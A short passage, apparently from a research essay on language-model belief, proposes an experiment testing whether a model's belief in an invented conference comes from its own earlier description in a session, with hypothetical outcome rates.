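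All of these studies concern things the model had learned about in training. The weights may contain no belief about an invented conference, and whatever a session believes about it might come entirely from that session's earlier words. Dutta and colleagues' method could test this. A researcher would save sessions in which a model has described Methods in Intelligent Human, then ask in each one whether the conference exists, once with the description and once with a neutral reply in its place. Suppose the model says yes 10% of the time in new sessions, 90% after the description and 10% after the neutral reply. Then the description produced the apparent belief, and no earlier belief is needed to explain it. If the rate is still 90% after the neutral reply, the user's question was enough to produce the belief. If the rate is 10% in all three cases, the model usually denies the existence of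 a conference it has just described, and treating each session as a separate believer would not remove the contradiction because it occurs within one session.
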